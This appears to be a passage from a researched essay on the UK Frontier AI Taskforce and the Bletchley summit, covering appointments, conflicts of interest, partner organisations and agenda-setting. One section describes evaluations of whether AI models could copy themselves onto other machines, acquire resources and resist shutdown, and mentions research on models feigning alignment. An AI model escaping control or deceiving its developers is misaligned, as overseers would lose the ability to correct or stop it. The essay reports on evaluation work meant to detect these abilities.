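| 24 April | Foundation Model Taskforce | "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" | Infrastructure for foundation models and "public service procurement" |
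| 18 June | Foundation Model Taskforce | "lead vital AI safety research" | No breakdown |
| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce | "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" | "Primarily" recruiting AI researchers, as Hogarth told the Lords on 12 September |

Between April and September 2023, the meaning of "safety" shifted from reliable products to national security. In the April announcement, Donelan said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in "the safety and reliability of such systems", and that the taskforce would prioritise this. She wanted safety so that the public and businesses would trust AI enough to use it. The UK government planned to start pilots in public services within six months and cited a forecast that AI would add 7 per cent to global GDP over a decade. The September progress report was about software that could help with cyberattacks and models of biology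 that could raise biosecurity threats.

In the June announcement, safety research was "a key focus" for the months before the summit, but the taskforce would also keep building British capabilities in foundation models. On 7 September the government gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as its reason for renaming the taskforce. Twelve days later ministers told UK Parliament that the new name was "explicitly acknowledging" the taskforce's role in evaluating such risks, which suggests that they saw the change as recognising work already under way.

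Hogarth can't have caused all of this, because Sunak had already announced a safety summit before Hogarth took over. The register of interests that DSIT later published gives 12 June as the start of his term but elsewhere dates his appointment to 14 June. Ministers must have approached him earlier, so his conversations with them may have overlapped with Sunak's change of tone. Even so, his own account suggests that others made the decision and he carried it out. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he recalled that the Prime Minister had instructed him to "rapidly build out a research team" that could help the government find suitable guardrails.

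The change between June and September is easier to trace to him. Baroness Harding, a committee member, asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities for Britain. "No, not at all," Hogarth said. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said that people working on frontier models had begun to warn about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the consequences of being late could be serious, so "we have chosen" to put national security first and build up other areas in parallel. He had learned from start-ups, he added, that people who try to do everything at once tend to do nothing. Harding observed that £100 million buys a lot of researchers, and the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether it was all going on salaries. Hogarth said he was only describing the spending so far. Little of what he described resembled the April plan to invest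 in infrastructure and procurement.

The most plausible reading is that ministers had decided to focus on safety and picked someone who already believed in it. Hogarth then narrowed the taskforce's broad brief. His reporting line and the summit deadline helped him do this, and national security officials had their own reasons to want the same thing.

Sunak may also have taken a phrase from Hogarth. Hogarth warned in the progress report, and again to the Lords, against AI companies "marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same words in his speech of 26 October. The expression is common in Britain, so this is weak evidence that he borrowed it. The substance of the essay had less influence. The taskforce could not control chips, close down private projects or put anyone under oath.

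### The shareholdings

In the essay Hogarth disclosed that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and America since 2014, including Anthropic and the European defence company Helsing. In June, Tech Monitor wrongly reported that he had made the 50 investments through Plural, and ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* similarly reported that he had backed more than 40 start-ups through the firm. Plural dates only from 2021, seven years after he started investing in AI. The difference affects how the government could deal with his conflicts of interest, because he could sell his own shares but not those belonging to a fund with other partners and investors.

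He had already promised in the essay to stop funding companies that contributed to the race, but to keep backing those working on safety or on narrow uses of AI. He admitted that Anthropic was a hard case, because it had put 42 per cent of its team on alignment in 2021 but he thought it was "locked in the same race" as the others. He still held a small stake in the company.

In its June announcement, the UK government said that Hogarth had agreed to a series of measures, including selling "personal holdings in companies building foundation models or foundation model safety tools", but it did not name the companies.

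Stowell raised the matter at the hearing on 12 September. Hogarth said that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, and that selling had been "reasonably expensive". He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and giving up valuable shares to do it. Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the details, for his protection as much as anyone's. Hogarth welcomed the suggestion, but thought there was a commercial reason to wait until the sales were complete. He named no companies either, so the committee did not learn from this exchange that he had been a shareholder in Stability AI. Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, was giving evidence beside him and had just welcomed his appointment.

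Stowell wrote to the department on 22 September. The first government statement after the letter was a press release of 18 October, quoted in The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a critical report by a journalistic non-profit. According to the quoted sentence, Hogarth and DSIT had a responsibility to identify and address any "actual, potential or perceived" conflicts. The sentence repeated the June announcement almost word for word and added no facts.

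Munby (2023) replied to Stowell the next day that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but that she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She offered a meeting instead. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding. Four months earlier, the government had said that these would apply from the start of Hogarth's role. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which drew on the work of The Citizens, reported that DSIT did not respond when asked what its conflicts policy meant in practice.

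The department published a fuller account on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after the appointment and after Labour had taken office. In it, DSIT identified four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic, whose shares he sold
- Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company, whose shares he sold
- Lakera, an AI security company, whose shares he sold
- Stability AI, where he "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from his shares

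Hogarth also sold his stake in the British AI firm Faculty, although officials had judged it out of scope. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, had welcomed the taskforce's funding in the April press release.

The sale terms were stricter than anything the government had described in 2023. Hogarth received what his shares were worth in June 2023, regardless of their value when the sale went through. This makes Munby's letter less troubling, since Hogarth could not profit from a delay in selling. The register does not give the dates of sale, so he may still have legally owned part of Anthropic in the summer of 2023, while the government was negotiating with the company over access to its models.

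Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural while he chaired the taskforce. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, to keep non-public information from his outside interests, and to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the taskforce's scope. The rules appear to exempt indirect holdings he had only as a minority, passive investor in a fund.

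The public account leaves out the joint statement, the size of each stake, the buyers, the arrangement for Stability AI, and the names of the companies that officials considered irrelevant. Helsing is not among the five companies named. Either Hogarth no longer held the shares, or DSIT had decided that a company selling AI to armed forces was irrelevant to the taskforce's work. DSIT could have made that judgement more easily in April 2023, when the taskforce was about public services, than in September, when it was about national security.

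On the published terms, Hogarth had no obvious way to profit from favouring Anthropic, and the suspicion that he might have done so looks weak. The department still handled disclosure badly. It could have given Stowell's committee most of what it released in 2024 a year earlier without revealing any prices, at least once the sales were complete. In the weeks before the Bletchley summit, critics had no way to check the promise of good conduct they had been given.

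### Between the investors and the advocates

Hogarth shared the AI risk organisations' assessment of the problem before he held any government post. He had signed their best-known letter, and he used their vocabulary and drew on Russell to describe extinction. He also owned part of Leahy's company. In the essay, he counted himself among the people whom Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and a sceptic, had mocked as "doomers".

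Hogarth had made his career as a founder and investor, and the government's account of him listed no posts at AI risk organisations. He knew the heads of the AI laboratories socially as well as professionally, and thought they were gifted people stuck in a bad competition, where a campaigner might have treated them as opponents. His access to ministers probably owed more to this background than to his opinions, if the June announcement reflects what they valued.

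Hogarth's distrust of monopolies does not fit the suspicion that he was simply there to help the biggest companies. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour while building Songkick and had "real scar tissue around monopolies". He worried that the public could not see what data had gone into closed models. He also warned that open models could not be recalled once released, and that malicious users had adapted some to produce images of child sexual abuse. Before June, he had held investments in both Anthropic, which kept its models closed, and Stability AI, which released open ones.

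Hogarth is best described as an ally of the AI risk organisations who came from the industry they were worried about. His appointment put someone who took their warnings seriously in charge of recruiting the government's experts, though as far as the official record shows, they did not arrange it.

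## The taskforce's advisers, staff and partner organisations

Hogarth's main power as chair of the taskforce was choosing people. He described his choices in two progress reports before the Bletchley summit, on 7 September and 30 October 2023. He named seven advisers, one of whom came from an AI risk organisation, and eleven partner organisations, four of which were AI risk organisations. He also named a handful of researchers. The share of them who came from AI risk organisations is harder to work out, because the government listed some of their past employers but not how many people came from each.

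### The advisory board

The board that the UK government announced on 7 September had more members from national security than from any other field. Anne Keast-Butler ran GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins was Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and Alex van Someren, a former venture capital investor, was Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, joined to speak about the use of AI in front-line services. Matt Clifford, who was also preparing the summit, became vice-chair.

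The other two members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers known for their concern about catastrophe. Bengio had advised on the pause letter and signed the extinction statement. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, quoted him as saying there had been "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public" compared with the money going into AI's capabilities. Christiano was the only member from an AI risk organisation, ARC. Its testing team, ARC Evals, became a partner of the taskforce on the day he joined the board.

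People worried about catastrophe therefore held two of the seven seats, or one on a strict definition. The number would matter more if the board had taken decisions. On 19 September ministers said its members would "guide and shape" the taskforce's work, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The same statement said that a senior official in DSIT oversaw the taskforce's civil servants and reported to the permanent secretary. It mentioned no power for the board over budgets, hiring or contracts. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported that board members would "oversee" the development of new approaches to risk, which goes further than anything ministers told Parliament.

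The board may never have had written terms of reference. An MP asked for the taskforce's terms that October. The minister's reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, described the fixed terms of the old AI Council's members but gave no terms for the taskforce. No minutes of the board's meetings appear to be public.

The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which ministers disbanded that September, had worked more openly. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation minutes advisory board meeting 1* records that the interim chair confirmed nobody had new interests to declare and that members discussed their terms of reference. One member told The Record that the members' mixed backgrounds had helped give the centre its independence. Future advice would leave fewer records because, according to the same member, officials had said they would contact individual experts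 from a pool when a project needed advice.

The government could have published the board's terms of reference and its members' interests without revealing secrets, even though a board that includes the director of GCHQ was never going to publish everything it discussed. Christiano's seat is good evidence of access but very weak evidence of influence, because without some record of the advice, nobody outside can tell whether he or the three security officials persuaded the taskforce of anything.

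The board outlasted the taskforce. On 2 November the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the board would go on to advise the new institute. The institute could only inform policy. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told the House of Lords committee the same day that it was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation.

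### The research staff

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one full-time frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years' experience in the field and had put his PhD on hold to join the department in April. According to Hogarth, Michelle Donelan had recruited Rajkumar, who had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety.

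That is a large claim about a doctoral student a few months into a government job, and Hogarth didn't say which efforts he meant. If it is even partly right, Rajkumar deserves more attention than he usually gets. He was working at the ministry before the Downing Street meeting, the summit announcement and Hogarth's appointment, so he could have influenced the change of emphasis, which was already under way when the later recruits arrived.

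Hogarth then hired quickly. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford University, where he led a machine learning group. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group worked on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme in the weeks before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described Krueger's role as "consultative".

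The first progress report says that the team also included researchers with experience from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, CAIS and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. Redwood is a Californian non-profit that does technical work on AI safety. The last three on the list are AI risk organisations, but the list does not give the number of researchers from each organisation.

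Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience at the frontier of AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. He was open about this measure and used it consistently, but it doesn't distinguish five people with ten years each from twenty-five with two, or a decade spent making models more powerful from a decade spent studying how they fail.

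The two senior recruits announced on 30 October were Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury. Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of AGI, including the regulation of frontier AI and safety protocols for future models. The UK government recommended her doctoral thesis to readers of the second report who wanted to read more. Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and had led a team at Twitter working on ethics, transparency and accountability in machine learning. That summer she had led the largest public red-teaming event for generative AI, at the hacker conference DEF CON, where members of the public tried to make the models misbehave. The taskforce wanted her to work on the social effects of AI and on what it called safety infrastructure.

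Chowdhury does not fit easily with the view that the taskforce was a branch of EA, because she worked on the harm that AI systems were already doing, which critics said the government was neglecting. But she joined two days before the summit, when much of the research to be shown there must already have been finished.

Near the end of the second report, Hogarth wrote that on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area he discovered that people he didn't know about had been "rooting for the Taskforce behind the scenes". AI researchers had been telling their contacts to join, and others had been using up goodwill with the heads of their companies to argue that the taskforce's work was important. He thanked them as an "emerging international network of people who take this technology seriously".

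Hogarth's account is some of the best evidence of how the AI risk community helped. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues had described a group that steers its members' careers through trust and personal advice, and Hogarth described something similar helping a British ministry. He named nobody, and some of these people may have had no connection with EA or any AI risk organisation. But the department couldn't match the companies' salaries, and it clearly benefited from people who told their friends that the job was worth taking.

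The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, was a career official rather than a researcher. He had led Sunak's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the American officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Ilott may have mattered as much as any of the scientists in getting things done, because he knew how Downing Street worked, while Hogarth said he was still learning to speak "civil service".

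### Eleven partners

The taskforce used the word "partnership" for several different arrangements. It had paid contracts with some organisations and took two people on secondment from another. In its first report, it said only that it would be "engaging with" Redwood Research and a team at RAND, the American research institute. The second report counted all of these equally in its total of eleven.

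| Partner | Work for the taskforce | Type of body, and main funding where known | Known value of 2023 contracts | AI risk organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assessing risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit | Non-profit; Open Philanthropy gave grants to ARC | Not known | Yes |
| Redwood Research | Contributing to the same risk assessments | Non-profit | Not known | Yes |
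| CAIS | Linking the taskforce with other scientists | Non-profit; grants from Open Philanthropy | Not known | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Understanding how people might lose control of AI systems | AI safety organisation | Not known | Yes |
| RAND | Contributing to the same risk assessments as ARC Evals | Non-profit research institute | Not known | No |
| Trail of Bits | Testing models' abilities in cyberattack and defence | Security company | £658,800 | No |
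| Faculty | Finding out how far language models help a novice to do harm | AI company, with many government contracts | £487,325 | No |
| Advai | Looking for weaknesses in AI systems | AI company that grew out of Ministry of Defence contracts | £122,870 | No |
| Gryphon Scientific | Studying language models as a tool in the life sciences | Research consultancy | £52,776 | No |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Developing tests of models' social effects | Non-profit | Not known | No |
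| OpenMined | Building software to let researchers study models | Non-profit | Not known | No |

The four partners with known contracts are all commercial firms. Trail of Bits, an American company, got the most. Its first contract, worth £164,700, began on 24 July, five weeks after the government named Hogarth as chair, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's website for public contracts. The official description still said that the taskforce would support the safe use of foundation models "across the economy", much as ministers had promised in April, but the department bought a set of tests of cyber capabilities. The site lists another contract for £88,000 in early September, and a third, for £406,100, followed on 18 September. The notice for the third, DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), stated that the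 department had held no competition because only Trail of Bits could do the work.

Faculty received £487,325 for two months' work ending on the day after the summit. The Contracts Finder notice records this as a direct award for a "unique capability" but gives little detail about it. CFOtech UK described the task as measuring how large language models could improve what "a novice bad actor" can do, and how future systems might increase the risk. Advai's notice was almost as short and gave the contract's value as £122,870. In the company's own announcement, Carruthers (2023) described Advai as a firm that had grown out of defence contracts. Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, a page of public spending data, lists a smaller contract on language models and rapid progress in the life sciences.

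These contracts come to about £1.3 million, a small part of the taskforce's £100 million. Payments to the other seven partners are harder to trace. Some of the non-profits may have worked for little or nothing, and others may have had contracts too small or too sensitive to attract notice. The known payments went to firms working on cyberattacks, biology and the weaknesses of AI systems, subjects that a national security official would want to study anyway. They don't suggest that the taskforce was simply a source of public money for the AI risk organisations.

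Three partner organisations fit especially poorly with the description of the taskforce as EA-run. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems and had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The Collective Intelligence Project designs ways for the public to take part in decisions about new technology, and its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the taskforce on secondment to develop "social evaluations". OpenMined builds open-source tools for managing access to data and models. All of this work was useful to the taskforce whether or not the people involved believed that AI might cause extinction.

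Findings from the contracts with Faculty, Advai and Gryphon were to go into presentations and roundtable discussions at the Bletchley summit, according to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), which reprinted the start of the government's announcement.

### From a fear of losing control to a test

ARC Evals made a more distinctive contribution than the contractors did. It tested models for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", which gave officials something they could measure. The idea that AI might escape human control is otherwise difficult for a ministry to work with, because nobody can observe the event before it happens and experts disagree about whether it ever will.

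A developer can switch off a model that runs only on the developer's computers. A model would be much harder to shut down if it could copy itself onto other machines, find the money or computing power to keep running, and change its approach when people tried to stop it. This would require several fairly ordinary skills, such as setting up software on a rented server or recovering from an error without help. A tester can set tasks that require those skills, give the model suitable tools, and record how far it gets.

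Such tests let officials examine what a particular model can do now instead of arguing about the future. An official with no opinion on extinction can still ask whether the newest system can install a copy of itself on another computer. A government can also act before any disaster by repeating the tests on each new model to see whether abilities like this are improving.

The tests measure only what a model can do, and a model that is able to escape might never try. A model that fails might still succeed with better tools or more careful prompting. Apollo Research, which joined at the end of October, studied "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. According to the second report, the taskforce worked with Apollo to understand how people might lose control of AI systems. The ten-minute demonstrations that the taskforce prepared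 for the summit also covered loss of control, along with misuse, harm to society and unpredictable progress.

The government continued this work after the summit. In a profile of Leung for TIME, Perrigo wrote that her main task at AISI was testing whether models could help people carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks. He separately mentioned a "more speculative" set of tests for whether AI systems could escape their designers' control. After ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, DSIT bought research on cyber and autonomous capabilities under a single contract, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Stotles' procurement listing puts the contract's value at £5 million and gives the supplier as Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research organisation with roots in EA.

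ARC Evals' role is stronger evidence of influence than the advisory board. ARC Evals had a specific testing method and had tried it on unreleased models before the taskforce took its later form. It then took a documented role in the government's programme, and the government later ran and paid for tests of the same general kind. OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier cooperation with ARC Evals must also have made the method look respectable to officials. This doesn't show that ARC Evals caused the government to care about safety, since Sunak had announced the summit and promised early access to models before any of these partnerships began. The AI risk organisations seem to have had more effect on which dangers the government tested for once it had decided to test.

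Even there, they had only a partial effect. The earliest known contract was for cyber tests, and Leung's job a year later was still mostly about attacks by people. Work on autonomy was an addition to a programme that security officials could have designed without help from ARC Evals.

### What The Citizens alleged

In October 2023 The Citizens published its investigation into the taskforce's members, which mainly targeted four people. It called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest" and argued that technology companies' money and EA ideas together explained the government's focus on distant dangers. Byline Times ran a version for a wider readership.

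The allegations about Christiano are the most detailed. He worked at OpenAI until 2021. The Citizens reported that in 2017 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI, his employer, $30 million, and that he was living with Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky later advised ARC, which had received a lot of money from EA funders and was now a partner of the British government. Byline Times added that Christiano was on the board of Ought, which received $5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022.

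Open Philanthropy had evidently disclosed the connection behind the 2017 grant, since The Citizens linked to a section of the funder's own website headed "relationship disclosures". Who somebody once lived with is also weak evidence of how they would advise the British government six years later. It is harder to dismiss the concerns that Christiano advised the taskforce while his own organisation was its partner, and that he may have kept a financial interest in OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the taskforce wanted to test. Neither publication claimed that he had kept such an interest, and the department didn't answer when they asked.

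The figures for Krueger need more care. The Citizens listed five sums from EA funders:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, a further grant | $250,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 |
| EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 |
| Total | $2,340,000 |

The Citizens wrote that Krueger "has received significant funding" from these bodies. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million, which makes it sound like income. A researcher who runs a university laboratory often wins grants in his own name, but the university normally holds the money and spends it on students, staff and computing. Some of these funds also pay individuals directly, so part of the total could have been income, particularly the smaller sums. But the published list omits dates, purposes and whether the recipient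 was Krueger or a university, so it doesn't support the word "personally". The amounts are The Citizens' own figures.

Krueger had helped to arrange a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Mila, the Montreal institute where he had studied under Bengio. This grant is separate from the sums of about the same size mentioned above. The Citizens also noted that he had worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in or near the EA movement.

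The grants could still have mattered. A young professor whose research group depends on a few funders for its size has a reason to stay interested in what interests them, even if he makes no money from it himself. But that is a concern about which research gets done and who becomes an expert, and the remedy is a wider range of advisers rather than selling shares, as Hogarth did.

The Citizens' case against Bengio concerned Google's funding of Mila, his research institute. Mila had received $4.5 million from the company over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and another $1.5 million in 2022, or $10 million altogether. Again, this money went to an institute and was not a salary. The case also fits poorly with Bengio's conduct, because he had helped with the pause letter, and Google's own laboratory was among its targets. Byline Times conceded that Mila's dependence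 on Google might reflect a shortage of public money for research.

The Citizens had also found a more personal interest, which Byline Times left out. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the American software firm ServiceNow bought in 2020 for $230 million. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, and he stayed on as a research adviser. The firm also sold software to the National Health Service and several British ministries. The Citizens asked whether those sales had anything to do with his appointment but offered no evidence that they had, and ServiceNow was not among the taskforce's partners.

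Clifford's case was different because it involved an ordinary business relationship and had nothing to do with EA. Of the four cases, it was the closest to what most people mean by a conflict of interest. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. By 2023 Hassabis was running Google DeepMind and Suleyman was running Inflection AI. Clifford was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, but he remained a co-founder, and he was advising a body that would test models from his investors' companies.

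The Citizens' investigation mixes two complaints, that technology companies had bought influence and that a philosophical movement had captured the taskforce, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other. The Citizens also treated the people it investigated as if they were the whole taskforce. It called Christiano an "integral part" of the taskforce, though he advised it from outside, and described Krueger as "core", though his role was temporary and consultative. It didn't examine the three security officials. It asked why the government had not looked for experts with "a different outlook", but didn't mention Trail of Bits or the Collective Intelligence Project, both of which the September report had named.

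The investigation also overlooked one of the taskforce's own contracts. By the time the investigation was published, the government had given Faculty, a company in which Hogarth had held shares, nearly half a million pounds without a competition. His agreement with DSIT covered such cases, so there may have been nothing wrong, but the contract was at least worth asking about.

### The department's rules and its silence

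The first progress report had one sentence on conflicts of interest: all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy, and the usual rules on taking outside jobs would apply when people left. Munby repeated this in her letter to the Lords that October. The rest of the letter was about Hogarth, and she said nothing specific about the board.

IBTimes UK reported that the advisers had joined in an individual capacity. Its garbled sentence about their "procurement deals" seems to mean that they were to keep out of decisions on contracts involving their own organisations. If so, the government had thought about a case like Christiano's. Such a rule would cover a contract with ARC Evals but not advice to test for autonomous replication, even though that advice would also help an organisation that specialised in such tests.

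DSIT didn't answer Byline Times's questions about the policy and about Christiano's interest in OpenAI, or its request for a general comment.

The department could have answered its critics by saying that few people outside this circle of funders had the necessary skills. It doesn't seem to have done so, but Hogarth came close. In the first report he called his recruits "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", and in the second he said that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been the taskforce's hardest challenge. Pay for machine learning specialists had risen sharply, and the government could not match it. Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI, according to Perrigo.

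This defence is convincing for some of the work. As Hogarth had pointed out in his essay, few people worked on alignment, and EA donors had paid for much of the early research. Anyone who wanted tests for autonomous replication in the summer of 2023 would probably have talked to ARC Evals. But the funders were partly responsible for the shortage, because they had decided which questions to pay people to study. A government that hired by experience in the field would therefore tend to get people who already thought those questions were important.

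The defence is much less convincing for cyberattacks, biology and social harm, because the taskforce found capable people elsewhere when it looked, such as Khlaaf, Chowdhury and the scientists at Gryphon. Officials also used the argument from scarcity freely, to justify awarding contracts without competition to two commercial firms, Trail of Bits and Faculty. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* notes that when Faculty later won testing work for AISI, also without competition, some people questioned whether it was really the only company in Britain that could have done it.

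The scarcity of qualified advisers also has no bearing on whether the government should disclose their interests. If Christiano was one of the few people in the world who could give a certain kind of advice, the government had a good reason to appoint him, but no obvious reason not to say whether he had an interest in OpenAI.

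## How the Bletchley summit's agenda was set

The taskforce's staff and partners prepared research for the Bletchley summit, but Rishi Sunak chose two personal representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to negotiate its agenda. When the government announced the summit in June 2023, it described the subject only broadly, as the risks of AI. By late September officials had narrowed this to misuse and loss of control, two dangers at the centre of the AI risk organisations' work. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They kept both dangers in the text, avoided the word "extinction", and brought back several subjects that the British had wanted to leave to other forums.

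### The prime minister's two representatives

Clifford had a background in start-ups and knew the AI companies. He and Alice Bentinck, both former McKinsey consultants, founded Entrepreneur First in 2011 to back talented individuals before they had a company, and often before they had an idea for one. By the summer of 2023 he was also chairing ARIA and advising on the taskforce. Black was a career official whom the technology news site DIGIT described as a former deputy national security adviser. He had also been Britain's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, at the G7 and G20, and knew how to get governments that disagreed to accept a text.

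On 5 June, two days before Sunak announced the summit, Clifford told TalkTV in an interview that the models he expected within two years could help someone kill many people, though not all of humanity. He mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks. Asked when computers might surpass human intelligence, he said that nobody knew and that two years was at the most optimistic end of the range of predictions. Some headlines presented this as a warning that humanity had two years to save itself. Clifford wrote on Twitter that the headlines did not reflect his views. He said that the short-term and long-term risks were both real, but that experts held a wide range of opinions about them.

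The clarification didn't change his main point. He thought that people would soon be able to do serious harm with AI, and that systems beyond human control were a more distant and uncertain danger. The summit later covered both risks. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, a page on a government website, Clifford named misuse and loss of control as the biggest potential risks for the global community. The interview is good evidence that one of the summit's organisers was worried about catastrophe before serious planning began. It doesn't show where that worry came from, and he had not worked at an AI risk organisation.

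### Where "frontier AI" came from

The best-known early source for the term "frontier AI" is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors. They defined it as highly capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to severely endanger public safety. They wanted governments to set safety standards for such models, require developers to register and report their work, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

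The authors' employers were a mixture of AI risk organisations, AI developers and others:

- GovAI, CLTR and CSER
- OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere for AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere
- universities including Toronto, Harvard and Virginia
- think tanks, the Collective Intelligence Project and the American law firm Akin Gump

Critics who suspected that companies and AI risk organisations were writing policy together could see this as a very clear example. But the paper can't have introduced the word "frontier" to the British government, because officials had already mentioned "frontier systems" when they announced the summit on 7 June. Developers and policy researchers were using the term that spring, and officials could have heard it from either group. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the summit, officials acknowledged that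 their definition built on others from "various civil society and corporate actors", but they didn't name any.

They also changed the meaning of "frontier AI" to any highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. The British definition left out danger, so officials had to argue separately that the models were dangerous. Under it, a model also stops being frontier AI as soon as better models overtake it. This definition suited a government that wanted to discuss the newest systems without regulating them. A regulator using Anderljung's version would have had to decide which abilities were dangerous enough to count.

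Several people who wrote the paper went on to work with the government. Jade Leung and Divya Siddarth joined the taskforce. Sara Hooker of Cohere for AI reviewed the government's main discussion paper for the summit, and Shahar Avin of CSER, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and the economist Anton Korinek advised on an annex to it. The paper could plausibly have influenced official thinking through them after July. The government adopted its vocabulary and took an interest in testing, but did not adopt registration or licensing.

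### Five objectives and two risks

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit and announced that Black and Clifford were starting talks with other countries and some of the companies. The objectives were:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for continued international collaboration
- appropriate safety measures for individual organisations to take
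- areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
- a demonstration of how safe development would allow people to use AI for good around the world

A government could accept all five of the summit's objectives without believing that AI might cause human extinction or committing to pass a law. The research objective was the closest to the AI risk organisations' own work, because ARC Evals and others were already testing models.

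The only specific danger officials mentioned that day was that AI might spread information that could undermine biosecurity. Their introduction to the summit, published three weeks later on 25 September, named two categories of risk. The first was misuse, for example if AI helped someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that "we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", which is the language of alignment research. A concern of the AI risk organisations was now one of the two main subjects of an international summit.

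The timing is weak evidence that AI risk organisations influenced the summit's scope. The government announced the taskforce's work with ARC Evals and CAIS on 7 September, between the two publications. But the announcement of 4 September was short, and officials may simply have left loss of control out of it. Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the three chief executives in May.

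Officials limited which systems the summit would discuss as well as which risks. It would cover frontier models and a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as AI for bioengineering, but not low-risk narrow systems or less advanced foundation models. Misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation would not be main subjects. Officials said they did not mean to minimise these problems, but considered them "best addressed" by existing international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies.

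This was a reasonable division of labour, since a two-day meeting could not cover everything. Several international bodies were already working on fairness and privacy, and few were discussing what to do if people lost control of an AI system. But whatever the participants agreed, the arrangement meant that presidents, ministers and chief executives would give their attention to the dangers that AI risk organisations emphasised, while officials elsewhere dealt with harm that AI was already causing.

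### Consultation after the decision

The government consulted widely in the weeks before the summit, but mostly after it had chosen the subject. Michelle Donelan met civil society groups at the end of August, days before publishing the objectives. In October the government held four official events with the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI), the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society. The last was on 25 October, a week before the summit opened. Clifford also answered questions on X, and Donelan did the same on LinkedIn.

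The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of all 24 events, reported that participants broadly agreed with the risks chosen for the summit but raised many others, including deepfakes, disinformation, bias, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Some warned that complicated rules would favour technology giants over start-ups and could lead to regulatory capture. Others wanted Britain to encourage open-source AI. Officials said the summary might include views that only one participant had expressed, so it can't show how common any of these opinions were.

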